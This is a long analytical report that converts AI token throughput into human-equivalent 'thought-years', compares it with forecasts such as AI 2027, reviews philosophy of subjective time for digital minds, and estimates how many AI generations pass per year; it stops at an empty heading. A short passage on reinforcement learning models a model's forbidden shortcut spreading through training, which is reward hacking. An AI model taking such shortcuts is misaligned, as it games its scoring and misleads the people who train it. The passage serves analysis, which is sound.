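Only output tokens seem comparable to thought. Input tokens include the earlier conversation again for each reply, but a person who remembers a conversation doesn't live through it again before replying. Output tokens also include the reasoning that models write for themselves, which is the nearest thing they have to thinking in words.

The table below converts three published totals. The output columns assume that models read either 8 tokens for each one they write, Epoch AI's setting for general use, or 25, its setting for coding agents.

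| Source of tokens | All tokens per second | Thought-years per year, counting all tokens | Output only, at 8 to 1 | Output only, at 25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's service for developers, October 2026 | 530 million | 95 million | 11 million | 4 million |
| All Google services, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 210 million | 24 million | 8 million |
| All providers worldwide, early 2026 | 5 billion | 900 million | 100 million | 35 million |

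Rijo (2026) reports the figure for developers, nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The other two figures come from Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, which takes the world total from the research group Exponential View. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States.

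Of the two estimates for the world, 100 million thought-years a year is easier to believe than 35 million, which assumes that models read 25 tokens for each one they write. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was already producing 39 million thought-years a year in autumn 2025. Either the world's models read fewer than 25 tokens for each one they write, or the estimate for OpenAI is too high.

On either ratio, actual output was about 3% of what the Blackwell chips could have produced with Kimi K2.6. Developers use many of their chips for training and experiments (Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44% of its computing for inference), and the largest models need more computing per token than Kimi does. Demand also varies during the day, so a company can run short of chips even when the world has spare chips overall. Anthropic, for example, has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

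Epoch AI expects demand to outpace supply, because the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch's own figures for Google suggest slower growth more recently. Google processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 370 million per second, and 1.2 billion per second ten months later, which is growth of a little over fourfold a year. Rijo's figure for Google's developer service, a 40% rise in three months, is equivalent to 3.8-fold growth a year. At these rates, use grows only slightly faster than capacity.

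Customers may also spend too little to keep the chips running at full capacity. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing in their main estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Prices have fallen quickly so far and could fall enough to close the gap, but customers would still have to find a use for all that thinking.

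Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, they produced about a million tokens per employee per day. A person thinks the equivalent of roughly 490,000 tokens in a sixteen-hour day, so the models did about as much thinking per employee as two people would.

### The forecasts so far

Several well-known forecasts give a number of copies and a speed, so we can convert them to thought-years and compare them with what has happened.

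In 2023 Steinhardt predicted that the developer of a leading model in 2030 would have enough computing power to run it for 1.8 million years of human work, and that each copy would think five times as fast as a person. His years assume thinking around the clock, so they come to about 2.7 million thought-years. If Epoch AI's figure of 39 million a year is right, OpenAI's models were already doing 2.7 million every 25 days by autumn 2025, more than four years earlier than he predicted.

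*AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed. Its *Compute Forecast*, which gives the calculations behind the story, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at that speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power, mostly on specialised chips. The forecast assumes humans think at 10 words per second, so each copy would produce 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. In November 2025 the forecasters added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

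In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this forecast alongside an earlier estimate that the computing power available to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of that model at 10 words per second each.

| Estimate | Copies | Speed of each | Thought-years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
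| GPT-4, in *Counting AGIs* | 300,000 | 10 words per second | 0.7 million |
| Amodei, for about 2027, per million copies | 1 million | 10 to 100 times human | 15 to 150 million |
| *AI 2027*, the story | 300,000 | 50 times human | 36 million |
| AI 2027, compute forecast for the end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human | 118 million |
| OpenAI in autumn 2025, from Epoch AI's estimate | not estimated | not estimated | 39 million |

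AI output has already largely reached the volume that these forecasts describe. OpenAI's output in 2025 was about as large as that of the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027*. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode also already runs at the speed the forecasts describe.

However, Amodei and AI 2027 both assume that each copy is better than the best human experts, while the best public models in November 2026 still failed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Today's output is also spread over hundreds of millions of unrelated requests, whereas the copies in the forecasts work together on a few large goals, such as AI research.

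### Compared with all the years people have lived

The 8.3 billion people alive today are about 33 years old on average, so together they have lived about 270 billion years. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Most of them lived when a large share of people died in childhood. If the average life lasted 15 to 25 years, the lives of everyone ever born add up to between 1.8 and 2.9 trillion years.

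At 100 million thought-years a year, the world's AI systems would need 2,700 years to match the lives of the people now alive. They would need at least 18,000 to match everyone ever born. But the rate is rising. If output starts at *R* thought-years a year and multiplies by *g* each year, the total after *T* years is

R × (gᵀ − 1) / ln g

If R is 100 million and output grows fourfold a year, as Google's has recently, the total passes 270 billion years of thought after about six years, in 2032. Less than two years later, it passes the total for everyone ever born. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, the dates are about 2034 and 2037.

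Both projections require the world's output to grow several thousandfold before the total reaches 270 billion, and shortages of chips, electricity or customers could stop that growth well before then. The assumed speed of human thought matters less. Counting it at 4,200 words a minute would divide every machine total by eleven, but if output grows fourfold a year, that would delay the dates by less than two years.

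### Wide but shallow

The total across parallel copies doesn't show how long a single line of thought can be. A copy that writes 100 tokens per second for a whole year completes about 18 thought-years. Ten million such copies complete about 180 million, but no conclusion reached that year can depend on more than about 18 thought-years of consecutive steps. Sharing results between copies doesn't raise this limit, because a copy that builds on another's result has to wait for it.

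Recorded history is about 5,000 years deep in this sense. Newton could use Euclid's geometry because Euclid had finished it some two thousand years earlier. A system would have to write about 28,000 tokens per second to fit 5,000 consecutive thought-years into one calendar year. The small model on Taalas' chip writes 17,000 tokens per second, which would get it through about 3,000 thought-years.

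OpenAI's search on the Navier–Stokes problem ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If each agent thought 12 times as fast as a person, together they did about 1,800 years of thinking, counting 16 hours of thought as a day. The longest possible chain of reasoning was 88 × 12 hours, or 66 such days.

Many jobs contain some steps that have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that extra workers can speed up such a job. If a share *s* of the work is sequential and *N* workers divide the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

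1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a project would take one person ten years and 5% of the work is sequential, a thousand copies working at human speed would finish it in a little over six months. A million copies would finish only three or four days sooner, because nearly all the remaining time goes to the sequential part. Making each copy 12 times as fast would cut the six months to about 15 days. An operator may therefore choose fewer, faster copies even though total output falls.

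Parallel copies do best at searching, where many can try different things and only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt, at least one of 10,000 copies succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 100,000 almost always does. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent and the real odds are lower. Adding copies doesn't help if the answer takes more consecutive steps than any copy has time for, because *p* is then zero.

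Someone also has to divide the work, then check and combine the results. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that this could hold back AI research even after AI systems can do all of it, because progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can coordinate. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI labs employed about 10,000 people in 2025. If OpenAI's 7 million digital workers had all been doing AI research, there would have been 700 of them for each of those people.

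## Does a fast AI live through more time, or only do more work?

A fast AI does more work in a calendar hour than a slow one. Whether it also lives through more time depends on whether it has experiences. Even if it does, philosophers disagree about whether running faster means living through more time.

"Subjective time" can mean an amount of processing, which for a language model is a number of tokens. It can also mean felt duration, or how long an experience feels to whoever is having it. Some writers use it for an amount of life or welfare, meaning how much good or bad a period contains for someone. Estimates in thought-years measure only processing. Felt duration requires a conscious subject. Philosophers dispute whether welfare does too, or whether desires without consciousness would be enough. Derek Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, writes that current AI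 systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious.

### The argument that speed adds life

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could gain far more well-being per calendar year than people do. They expect such minds to think at least thousands of times as fast as humans. They argue that if a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, the benefit it gets from a longer life should be measured in subjective time. Their figure of thousands comes from comparing chips with neurons, which is a poor guide to thinking speed, but the argument also works for smaller numbers. A conscious system with a speed multiple of 12 would gain 12 subjective years of life per calendar year.

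The argument assumes that welfare adds up over subjective time. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) rejects this assumption but sets out the best case for it. He imagines that probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death, and that engineers use the recording to simulate her life several times at different speeds. One run finishes within an hour and another takes decades. If simulations can be conscious, every run produces the same experiences in the same order, and no simulated Simone can tell how fast her computer is. It seems to follow that each life contains the same amount of good and bad, so clock time can't be what matters. The essay *Which Computations Do I Care About?* states the underlying principle that two minds deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which of them you were.

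Mogensen replies that before calling two lives indistinguishable, we have to decide which moments to compare. If we compare them by the clock, the lives differ, because half an hour in, one Simone is middle-aged and the other is a newborn. Comparing them by stage of life already assumes that subjective time is what counts. Finding some way to pair the moments so that they match also isn't enough to show that two experiences are equally good or bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a steady pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. If we pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with moment 2*t* of the longer one, neither mind can tell the difference, but the longer pain still seems worse.

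This example is less decisive for digital minds than for biological ones. A computer could produce the two-second pain by running twice as many steps, or by running the same steps at half the speed. Someone who counts subjective time can agree that the extra steps make the pain worse but deny that running the same steps more slowly does.

Mogensen also considers the argument that all the runs are equal because they carry out the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies the order of the steps but not how long each one takes. He answers that this is a known gap in the model, since real minds exist in time. But that gap doesn't establish that how long the steps take affects how much someone suffers.

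### What could make time feel longer

Mogensen's main argument is about what felt duration consists of. Felt duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake.

A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Ian Phillips suggests in *Perceiving the passing* that we perceive duration partly relative to our own mental activity, so events seem slow when our thoughts race. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but sees no reason why racing thoughts should by themselves make a pain worse.

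Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, as a film does, and that each frame feels like one unit of time. A mind with more frames per second would then feel more time pass. Mogensen asks why dividing the same pain into more frames should make it worse. It would if people were briefly unconscious between frames and the extra frames filled those gaps. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap *y*, filling every gap multiplies the pain by at most

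1 + y/x

This could make a pain a thousand times worse only if the gaps were 999 times as long as the frames. People would then normally be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Even in that case, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

One objection is that pain is bad even though a description of it in terms of nerve signals also leaves out why. Mogensen answers that we all know what pain feels like, whereas our idea of felt duration is so hazy that we need a theory to understand what it is. He admits that someone may find a better theory than the two he examines. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2023) gave some credence to the idea that neither felt nor clock duration matters in itself.

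In *Subjective Duration* (2013), Geoffrey Lee denies that a stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. In his view, consciousness is a series of very short experiences, each presenting a small span of events all at once. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly. If both are in equal, steady pain for five minutes, they feel the same thing at every moment, so Lee concludes that neither pain is longer in itself. Slowly may have more thoughts during those minutes and may remember them as longer, but these are facts about mental states other than the pain.

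Lee also argues that felt duration isn't an amount of information. Closing your eyes greatly reduces the information reaching your mind, but time doesn't seem to speed up. Hearing picks out finer differences in time than vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly when you listen than when you look. Information affects how long something feels only if the mind has a clock that uses it. On this view, a high token rate doesn't by itself give a system more felt time.

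Lee's position has awkward consequences, which he accepts. On his view, five minutes of steady pain and fifteen feel intrinsically no different. Changing someone's later impression of a pain also changes the only felt length it has, although nobody thinks this would make the pain itself less bad. Anyone who can't accept these consequences can reject his starting point and hold, as the philosopher Barry Dainton does, that experiences are themselves processes with earlier and later parts.

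### What flickering lights reveal about animals

A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, and the rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. It is about 60 flashes per second for people and 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird. If felt duration were proportional to this frequency, a flycatcher would live through about 2.4 times as much time in an hour as a person does.

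In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft reasons that an animal with more subjective moments per second suffers more from a pain of the same intensity and clock length. He concludes that songbirds and honeybees probably suffer more per minute than comparable animals with slower experience. He puts the chance that species differ in this way at about 70%. One defence of his premise is that we measure happiness and suffering subjectively, so we should measure time subjectively too. *The subject in subjective time* objects that this overlooks a simpler reason why time matters, which is that it measures how much of an experience there is.

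Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports measured flicker thresholds for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to 200 flashes per second. Scientists either train an animal to respond when the flicker seems to stop or record the electrical response of its retina. Training often gives lower figures, since the retina may respond to flicker that the animal doesn't perceive.

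The case for linking fast vision to felt duration comes from evolution. Fast vision takes energy, so it should evolve only in animals that can use it. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to judge whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. Extra subjective time would help it make these decisions. But tsetse flies also have very fast vision, and if their behaviour is mostly reflex, they may benefit from it without any conscious deliberation.

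There is also direct evidence against a close link between flicker thresholds and felt duration. Flicker thresholds fall in dim light, but time doesn't seem to slow down or speed up when we enter a dark room. Bats and other animals that rely little on sight may have fast experience and slow vision. Schukraft gives only about a 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track felt duration, even under ideal conditions. In an experiment that Lee describes, volunteers fell from a high platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast to read. They read it no better than usual, though they later judged that their own falls had lasted much longer than other people's.

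None of this applies easily to language models. A model that receives text has no flicker threshold, and a faster chip doesn't let it process a prompt in finer detail. The comparison works better for a simulated brain with a camera. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of such a brain running a thousand times as fast as the original. The outside world would appear to it a thousand times slower.

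### The same thousand tokens at three speeds

Suppose a language model writes the same 1,000 tokens three times, from the same prompt and with the same random choices. It once takes a second, once takes an hour, and once works at the fast speed but stops for a day between tokens 500 and 501. A person thinking at 8.4 tokens per second would need about two minutes to get through the same amount. If we suppose for the sake of argument that the model is conscious, the two ways of counting give these results:

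| Run | Calendar time | Processing, in human thinking time | Life, counting subjective time | Life, counting clock time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 second | 2 minutes | The same in every run | 1 second |
| Slow | 1 hour | 2 minutes | The same in every run | Up to 1 hour |
| Interrupted | 1 day and 1 second | 2 minutes | The same in every run | 1 second |

The model does not use the time of day as an input when it computes a token, so token 501 comes out the same whether the model computes it a millisecond or a day after token 500. Nobody could tell from the text that a pause had happened, and if someone later asked the model how long the work had felt, it would give the same answer either way.

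Clock time is hard to count because the slow run could happen in two ways. The chips might work steadily for the whole hour, or they might compute each token in a millisecond and then serve other customers for 3.6 seconds, in which case the model's own computing still adds up to one second. Someone who thinks clock time matters has to say whether these two slow runs contain the same amount of experience, and whether anything continues during the day-long pause. Mogensen suggests that consciousness might work like a screen that holds each picture until the next one replaces it, but this seems far-fetched for weights sitting idle in memory.

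### How models judge elapsed time

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's idle periods "standby" and describes the model as isolated from time during them. The model's only information about the wait comes from its next input, such as a timestamp. While writing, it could in principle estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, if it has information about its own speed.

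To test whether models connect length with duration, Wang and colleagues gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. The six models were right between 67% and 92% of the time without further help, and between 93% and 100% of the time when given token counts.

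The researchers then added false timestamps that showed the longer reply as the quicker one, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the timestamps. When the prompt also gave token counts, the two smallest models scored 13% and 16%, because they mostly still chose the longer text. Two models trained to reason before answering scored 94% and 99%.

Wang and colleagues had language models compare other systems' transcripts, which a person could do equally well from a printed copy. They conclude that the models can perceive the passage of time, but the test supports only the narrower claim that they can judge duration. It doesn't show whether the models felt time pass.

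A system can also receive the time as a separate input. *ChronoState* (2026) gives a language model the elapsed clock time through a channel outside the visible text, and studies whether the system can use it to choose actions. It cites earlier work on "temporally blind" agents, which ignore the time between turns and so rely on outdated information or repeat tool calls unnecessarily. With such a channel, the day-long pause could change token 501, because it would change the model's inputs.

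### One experience or a million

If a million copies run the same computation, do they have a million experiences or one? *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they shared one experience, torturing someone would add no pain to the world when an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, so nobody could ever add any pain.

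Bostrom found only one author, Arnold Zuboff, who defended the opposite answer. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at either end of an operating table, with surgeons swapping them piece by piece. You never seem to move, yet by the end all your brain matter is on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there are still two brains at every stage, each with its own experience.

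Bostrom imagines splitting a computer's wires lengthwise with a layer of insulation to find out when one computer becomes two. This happens when each half could respond to different inputs independently of the other. If the insulation works only some of the time, he argues, there can be a fractional number of experiences.

By this test, copies that share a chip count as separate, because changing one customer's prompt leaves the other copies' calculations unchanged. If the operator computes an answer once and sends it to a million customers, that counts as one computation. Copies are rarely exact duplicates, because they mostly work on different texts, but when they are, a thought-year total counts the same thinking many times.

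If a million conscious copies each ran for a second, they would have 11.6 days of experience in total, but each would have lived for only a second. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* raises the objection that Shulman and Bostrom blur a similar distinction, between one mind that gains more from resources than any human and a large population that does so collectively.

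### What selection counts

How long a life feels can affect selection only indirectly, by changing how many successors a system leaves or what they inherit. For example, users might stop running systems that complain of boredom. Shulman and Bostrom treat reproduction separately from subjective speed. They write that a company that deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature copy of the newest edition, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime.

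Suppose one company runs a model at 1,000 tokens per second for a year without changing it, while another runs a model at 10 tokens per second and replaces it each month with the best of several altered versions. Each copy of the fast model completes about 178 thought-years, while a continuous run of the slow model would complete fewer than two. But only the slow model's lineage passes through new generations, twelve over the year, and that count doesn't depend on whether either model feels anything.

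## How many generations can AI systems pass through in a year?

An AI lineage passes through one to three generations a year if each generation needs a new large training run, and can pass through ten to twenty if developers retrain existing weights instead. A lineage of written instructions for agents could pass through more than ten thousand. A company that only copies a model creates no new generations.

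The counts differ so much because different things pass from one version to the next. A generation is one step of inheritance with variation, so its length depends on how long a changed version takes to make, test and spread:

generations per year = 365 / (days to produce a variant + days to evaluate it + days until it is copied)

The last term ends when the chosen variant replaces its parent or becomes the starting point for the next one.

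| What passes on | Produce | Evaluate | Copy | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and data, with new weights (90-day training run) | 90 days | 30 days | 10 days | 2.8 |
| Recipe and data, with new weights (longest run worth doing) | 262 days | 30 days | 10 days | 1.2 |
| Weights, after further training | 10 days | 7 days | 3 days | 18 |
| Instructions, memory or skill files | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 minute | 12,000 |
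| Everything, unchanged | none | none | seconds | 0 |

The two training run lengths, the 20-day total for further training, and the 40-minute test come from real systems or estimates. The other entries are assumptions.

### New models

A newly pretrained model starts from random weights, but it can still be a descendant of an earlier one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) counts architecture, training recipe, dataset and weights as things a model can inherit. Developers can also train a new model on an older one's output, which is called distillation.

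Training takes up most of each generation. According to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, recent large runs often took up to 90 days, as with Meta's Llama 3. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020.

This growth should stop at some point, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose that progress makes a given budget *g* times as effective each year, and that a run of *T* years keeps the technology it started with. For a fixed finishing date, the training achieved is proportional to

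T × g⁻ᵀ

which is largest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same price. Together these make *g* about 4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Faster progress makes long runs less worthwhile: if algorithms improved tenfold a year, the formula would give 4.6 months.

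Testing and release add to this. In late July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was training Gemini 4 (9to5Google, 2026). The first Gemini 4 model came out nine weeks later, so training, testing and release took at least that long. Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later, though OpenAI may have kept training it in between. Some developers also delay models deliberately.

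### Retrained models

Further training starts from existing weights and can take days or weeks. Companies rarely say how long this training took or which earlier model they started from, so release dates are the best public evidence. The table uses dates from Epoch AI for releases up to August 2026 and from news reports for later ones.

| Product line | Period | Releases | Average interval | Releases per year |
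|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 | May 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 71 days | 5 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 56 days | 6.5 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | March 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 81 days | 4.5 |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | May to September 2026 | 4 | 35 days | 10 |
| Google: Gemini 4 | September to November 2026 | 4 | 16 days | 22 |

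The shortest interval in the Flash line, between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8, was 20 days. If Google built 3.8 from 3.7, it made, tested and released the new version in that time, a pace of 18 generations a year. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Flash models need less computing to modify, so several teams can try different approaches at once. Google was much slower to release its larger Pro model. Pichai had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it still wasn't out in early September.

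Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, which looks like the fastest evolution of all, but four models need not be four generations. Argon came out on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, then Hydrogen and finally Neon in mid-November (商傳媒, *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破*, 2026). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis, which suggests that it is closer to a sibling of the others than a descendant. If all four came from one base model, they took one new pretraining run and some further training.

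Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, gives another reason for the pace. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He had also taken over Gemini's development in an August reorganisation, so we can't separate the effect of AI help from that of new management using the release dates alone.

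Companies also release related models on the same day. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) describes three Flash models released on 21 July. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded 3.5 Flash, while the other two were a cheaper version and one for finding security flaws. Counting all three as successive generations would give three generations instead of one.

A model's name doesn't show how much the model has changed. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 and GPT-5 scored 150, so there was no measurable gain. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* describes how DeepSeek replaced the preview of its flagship model with an official version that kept the same name and added a date. The new version arrived 111 days after the preview and scored six points higher. Scores can mislead too, because further training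 may alter a model's manner or goals without affecting its test results.

A stricter count includes only new pretraining runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That implies roughly 20 new models across all developers in 2026. By comparison, the Capabilities Index lists 58 models released between January and mid-August 2026, though many are too small to reach the threshold.

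But the stricter count leaves out real change. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, nearly half of what the best models now gain in a year. R1 counts as a new generation if generations are defined by models inheriting weights from earlier ones.

Release dates can also make the number of generations look too high or too low. Suppose two teams each take six months to develop a model and start three months apart. Their company releases a model every three months, but each team's lineage passes through only two generations a year. Unreleased models can have the opposite effect, because several generations could pass inside a company between two releases. According to the Journal's report, Google discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash. Google also said that long-running loops of AI agents, which "recursively evaluate and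 refine the underlying models", had sped up work on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Instructions, memory and skill files

An agent's instructions, memory and skill files (written procedures it reads when a job calls for them) are all text, so making a variant takes no longer than editing that text. When a person or the agent changes a file, the next agent that starts from it inherits the change. Researchers have already evolved prompts in this way.

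Testing takes up most of each generation. In OpenAI's simulated computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task. If 20 such tests run in parallel, a generation takes about 43 minutes, which gives the table's figure of 12,000 generations a year. If one copy does all 20 in a row, the number falls to about 650. If the operator waits a week each time to see how customers react, it falls to 52.

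Detecting small improvements takes many more tests. To reliably tell instructions that succeed 50% of the time from ones that succeed 55% of the time, an operator needs about 1,600 runs of each. One copy would take about three months to do all 3,200 runs, but 3,200 copies could do them in 40 minutes. Parallel copies can therefore shorten each generation to as little as the length of a single test.

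Hendrycks suggested that several AI generations might fit into a few minutes. Pretraining takes far longer than that, as does the further training behind today's releases. An AI system's instructions could change that quickly if testing each version took only seconds, as it might with a short question that has a known answer.

The range of possible change is also smaller, because the weights stay fixed. Dalla Riva proves that prompting can't enlarge the set of situations a frozen model can tell apart. If two situations lead to the same output under every possible prompt, no evolved prompt will separate them. This limit may be loose, since a large model can do a great deal under prompts nobody has tried. It also applies only to the model itself. An agent that gains a new tool, such as a program that checks calculations, may get information that distinguishes the two situations.

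### Unchanged copies

A company can start a new copy of a model in seconds, but this doesn't count as a generation because the copy adds nothing new to the lineage. Using that time as the generation length in the formula would give millions of generations a year even though no evolution had occurred.

Biologists count each division of a bacterium as a generation, even when the daughter cells have no mutations. Each division can introduce copying errors, however, which digital copying of software largely eliminates.

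Copying can still spread an existing variant. If a company has two versions of a model and moves all its customers to the better one, the population changes completely within hours. This completes one generation of selection, but further selection needs new variants.

### Agent lifetimes

An agent lifetime runs from the start of one job to its end, so there are far more lifetimes than generations. A slot here means enough computing power to keep one agent running all year, assuming a new run starts as soon as the last one ends. The table uses running times from earlier in this report, with GPT-5 writing 100 tokens per second.

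| Type of run | Length | Lifetimes per slot per year | Lifetimes per year in a million slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on an hour of human software work, low estimate | 17 minutes | 31,000 | 31 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra on a computer-use task | 40 minutes | 13,000 | 13 billion |
| GPT-5 on an hour of human software work, high estimate | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3,100 | 3.1 billion |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search | up to 88 hours | 100 | 100 million |

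If each run lasted 40 minutes, a million slots would produce as many agent lifetimes in nine years as there have been human births in all of history. Each lifetime would be short even when measured by thinking, because an agent with a speed multiple of 12 does at most eight hours of human thinking in 40 minutes, about one working day. All 13 billion lifetimes in a year could belong to a single generation if every agent started from the same weights and instructions.

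A run can leave behind saved notes, the operator's logs and anything the agent changed outside itself, such as code or sent messages. At 100 tokens per second, an agent could write 240,000 tokens in 40 minutes. If it leaves a 500-token note, about 0.2% of that text passes directly to its successor.

What an agent leaves behind can reach later agents at very different speeds. A note can affect the next run within seconds, while a log affects the weights only if the developer trains on it, which may be weeks or months later. Dalla Riva points out that models also shape their successors' environment, because the text they write enters later training data and the code they write becomes part of the infrastructure.

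### Does each training step count as a generation?

If a 90-day training run makes 100,000 small updates to a model's weights, it contains one generation or 100,000, depending on whether each update counts as a generation.

Dalla Riva argues that learning within a training run is development, like a child's learning. A child's brain changes constantly between birth and adulthood, but nobody counts those changes as generations. On this view, the things that evolve are whole trained models. Developers copy them, modify them, build successors from them or abandon them, and selection happens when better-performing models are more likely to have descendants.

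An experiment with very small language models shows the difference between training and selection. Dalla Riva trained them on Lisp, a programming language full of brackets, and varied the share of each model's training code that kept its brackets. Models that predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets were more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherited roughly the same share. Training taught each model about brackets, while selection between models raised the average share from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations.

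At the table's rates, 25 generations would take nearly nine years if each required a new 90-day pretraining run, or about 16 months if each used further training instead. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that commercial models already evolve as the theory assumes. In a real market, the tasks that matter keep changing, and a model's success may depend on which rivals are available.

The opposing view, that every update is a step of selection, is most persuasive for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries a problem several times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the update makes the better ones more likely. If *p* is the share of attempts that use some behaviour, an idealised update changes it to

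p′ = p × w / w̄

where *w* is the weight that the scoring gives the behaviour and w̄ is the average weight. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and each update raises the odds of the shortcut by 10%. After 48 updates it takes the shortcut about half the time. If updates are ten minutes apart, that takes eight hours.

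The argument is weaker for pretraining, where the training program calculates each update directly instead of choosing between rival attempts by the model.

The Price equation shows that the two views refer to different populations. If the population consists of models, a single model in training has no rivals, so the covariance is zero and all the change appears in the equation's other term, which covers differences between parents and successors. If the population consists of a model's attempts at a problem, the covariance is positive whenever scoring favours attempts with more of a trait.

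Dalla Riva's boundary is also less sharp than it looks, because fine-tuning counts as reproduction even though it consists of the same kind of updates as the original training. The difference is that someone fixes a version and compares it with others. If a developer retrained a model every night on the day's work and kept the new version only when it beat the old one, the lineage could pass through up to 365 generations a year.

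Whole models are the better unit to compare with human generations, because people also learn a great deal between one generation and the next. But an unwanted behaviour can spread during a single training run if the scoring happens to reward it.

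## How long does selection take in living populations?

A new variant that raises reproduction by 5% takes about 400 generations to spread through a population of 10,000. For humans, that is nearly 11,000 years. Breeders can change a species in ten or twenty generations by letting only a few animals reproduce. If a useful variant doesn't exist yet, it can take much longer to arise than to spread.

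### How long is a human generation?

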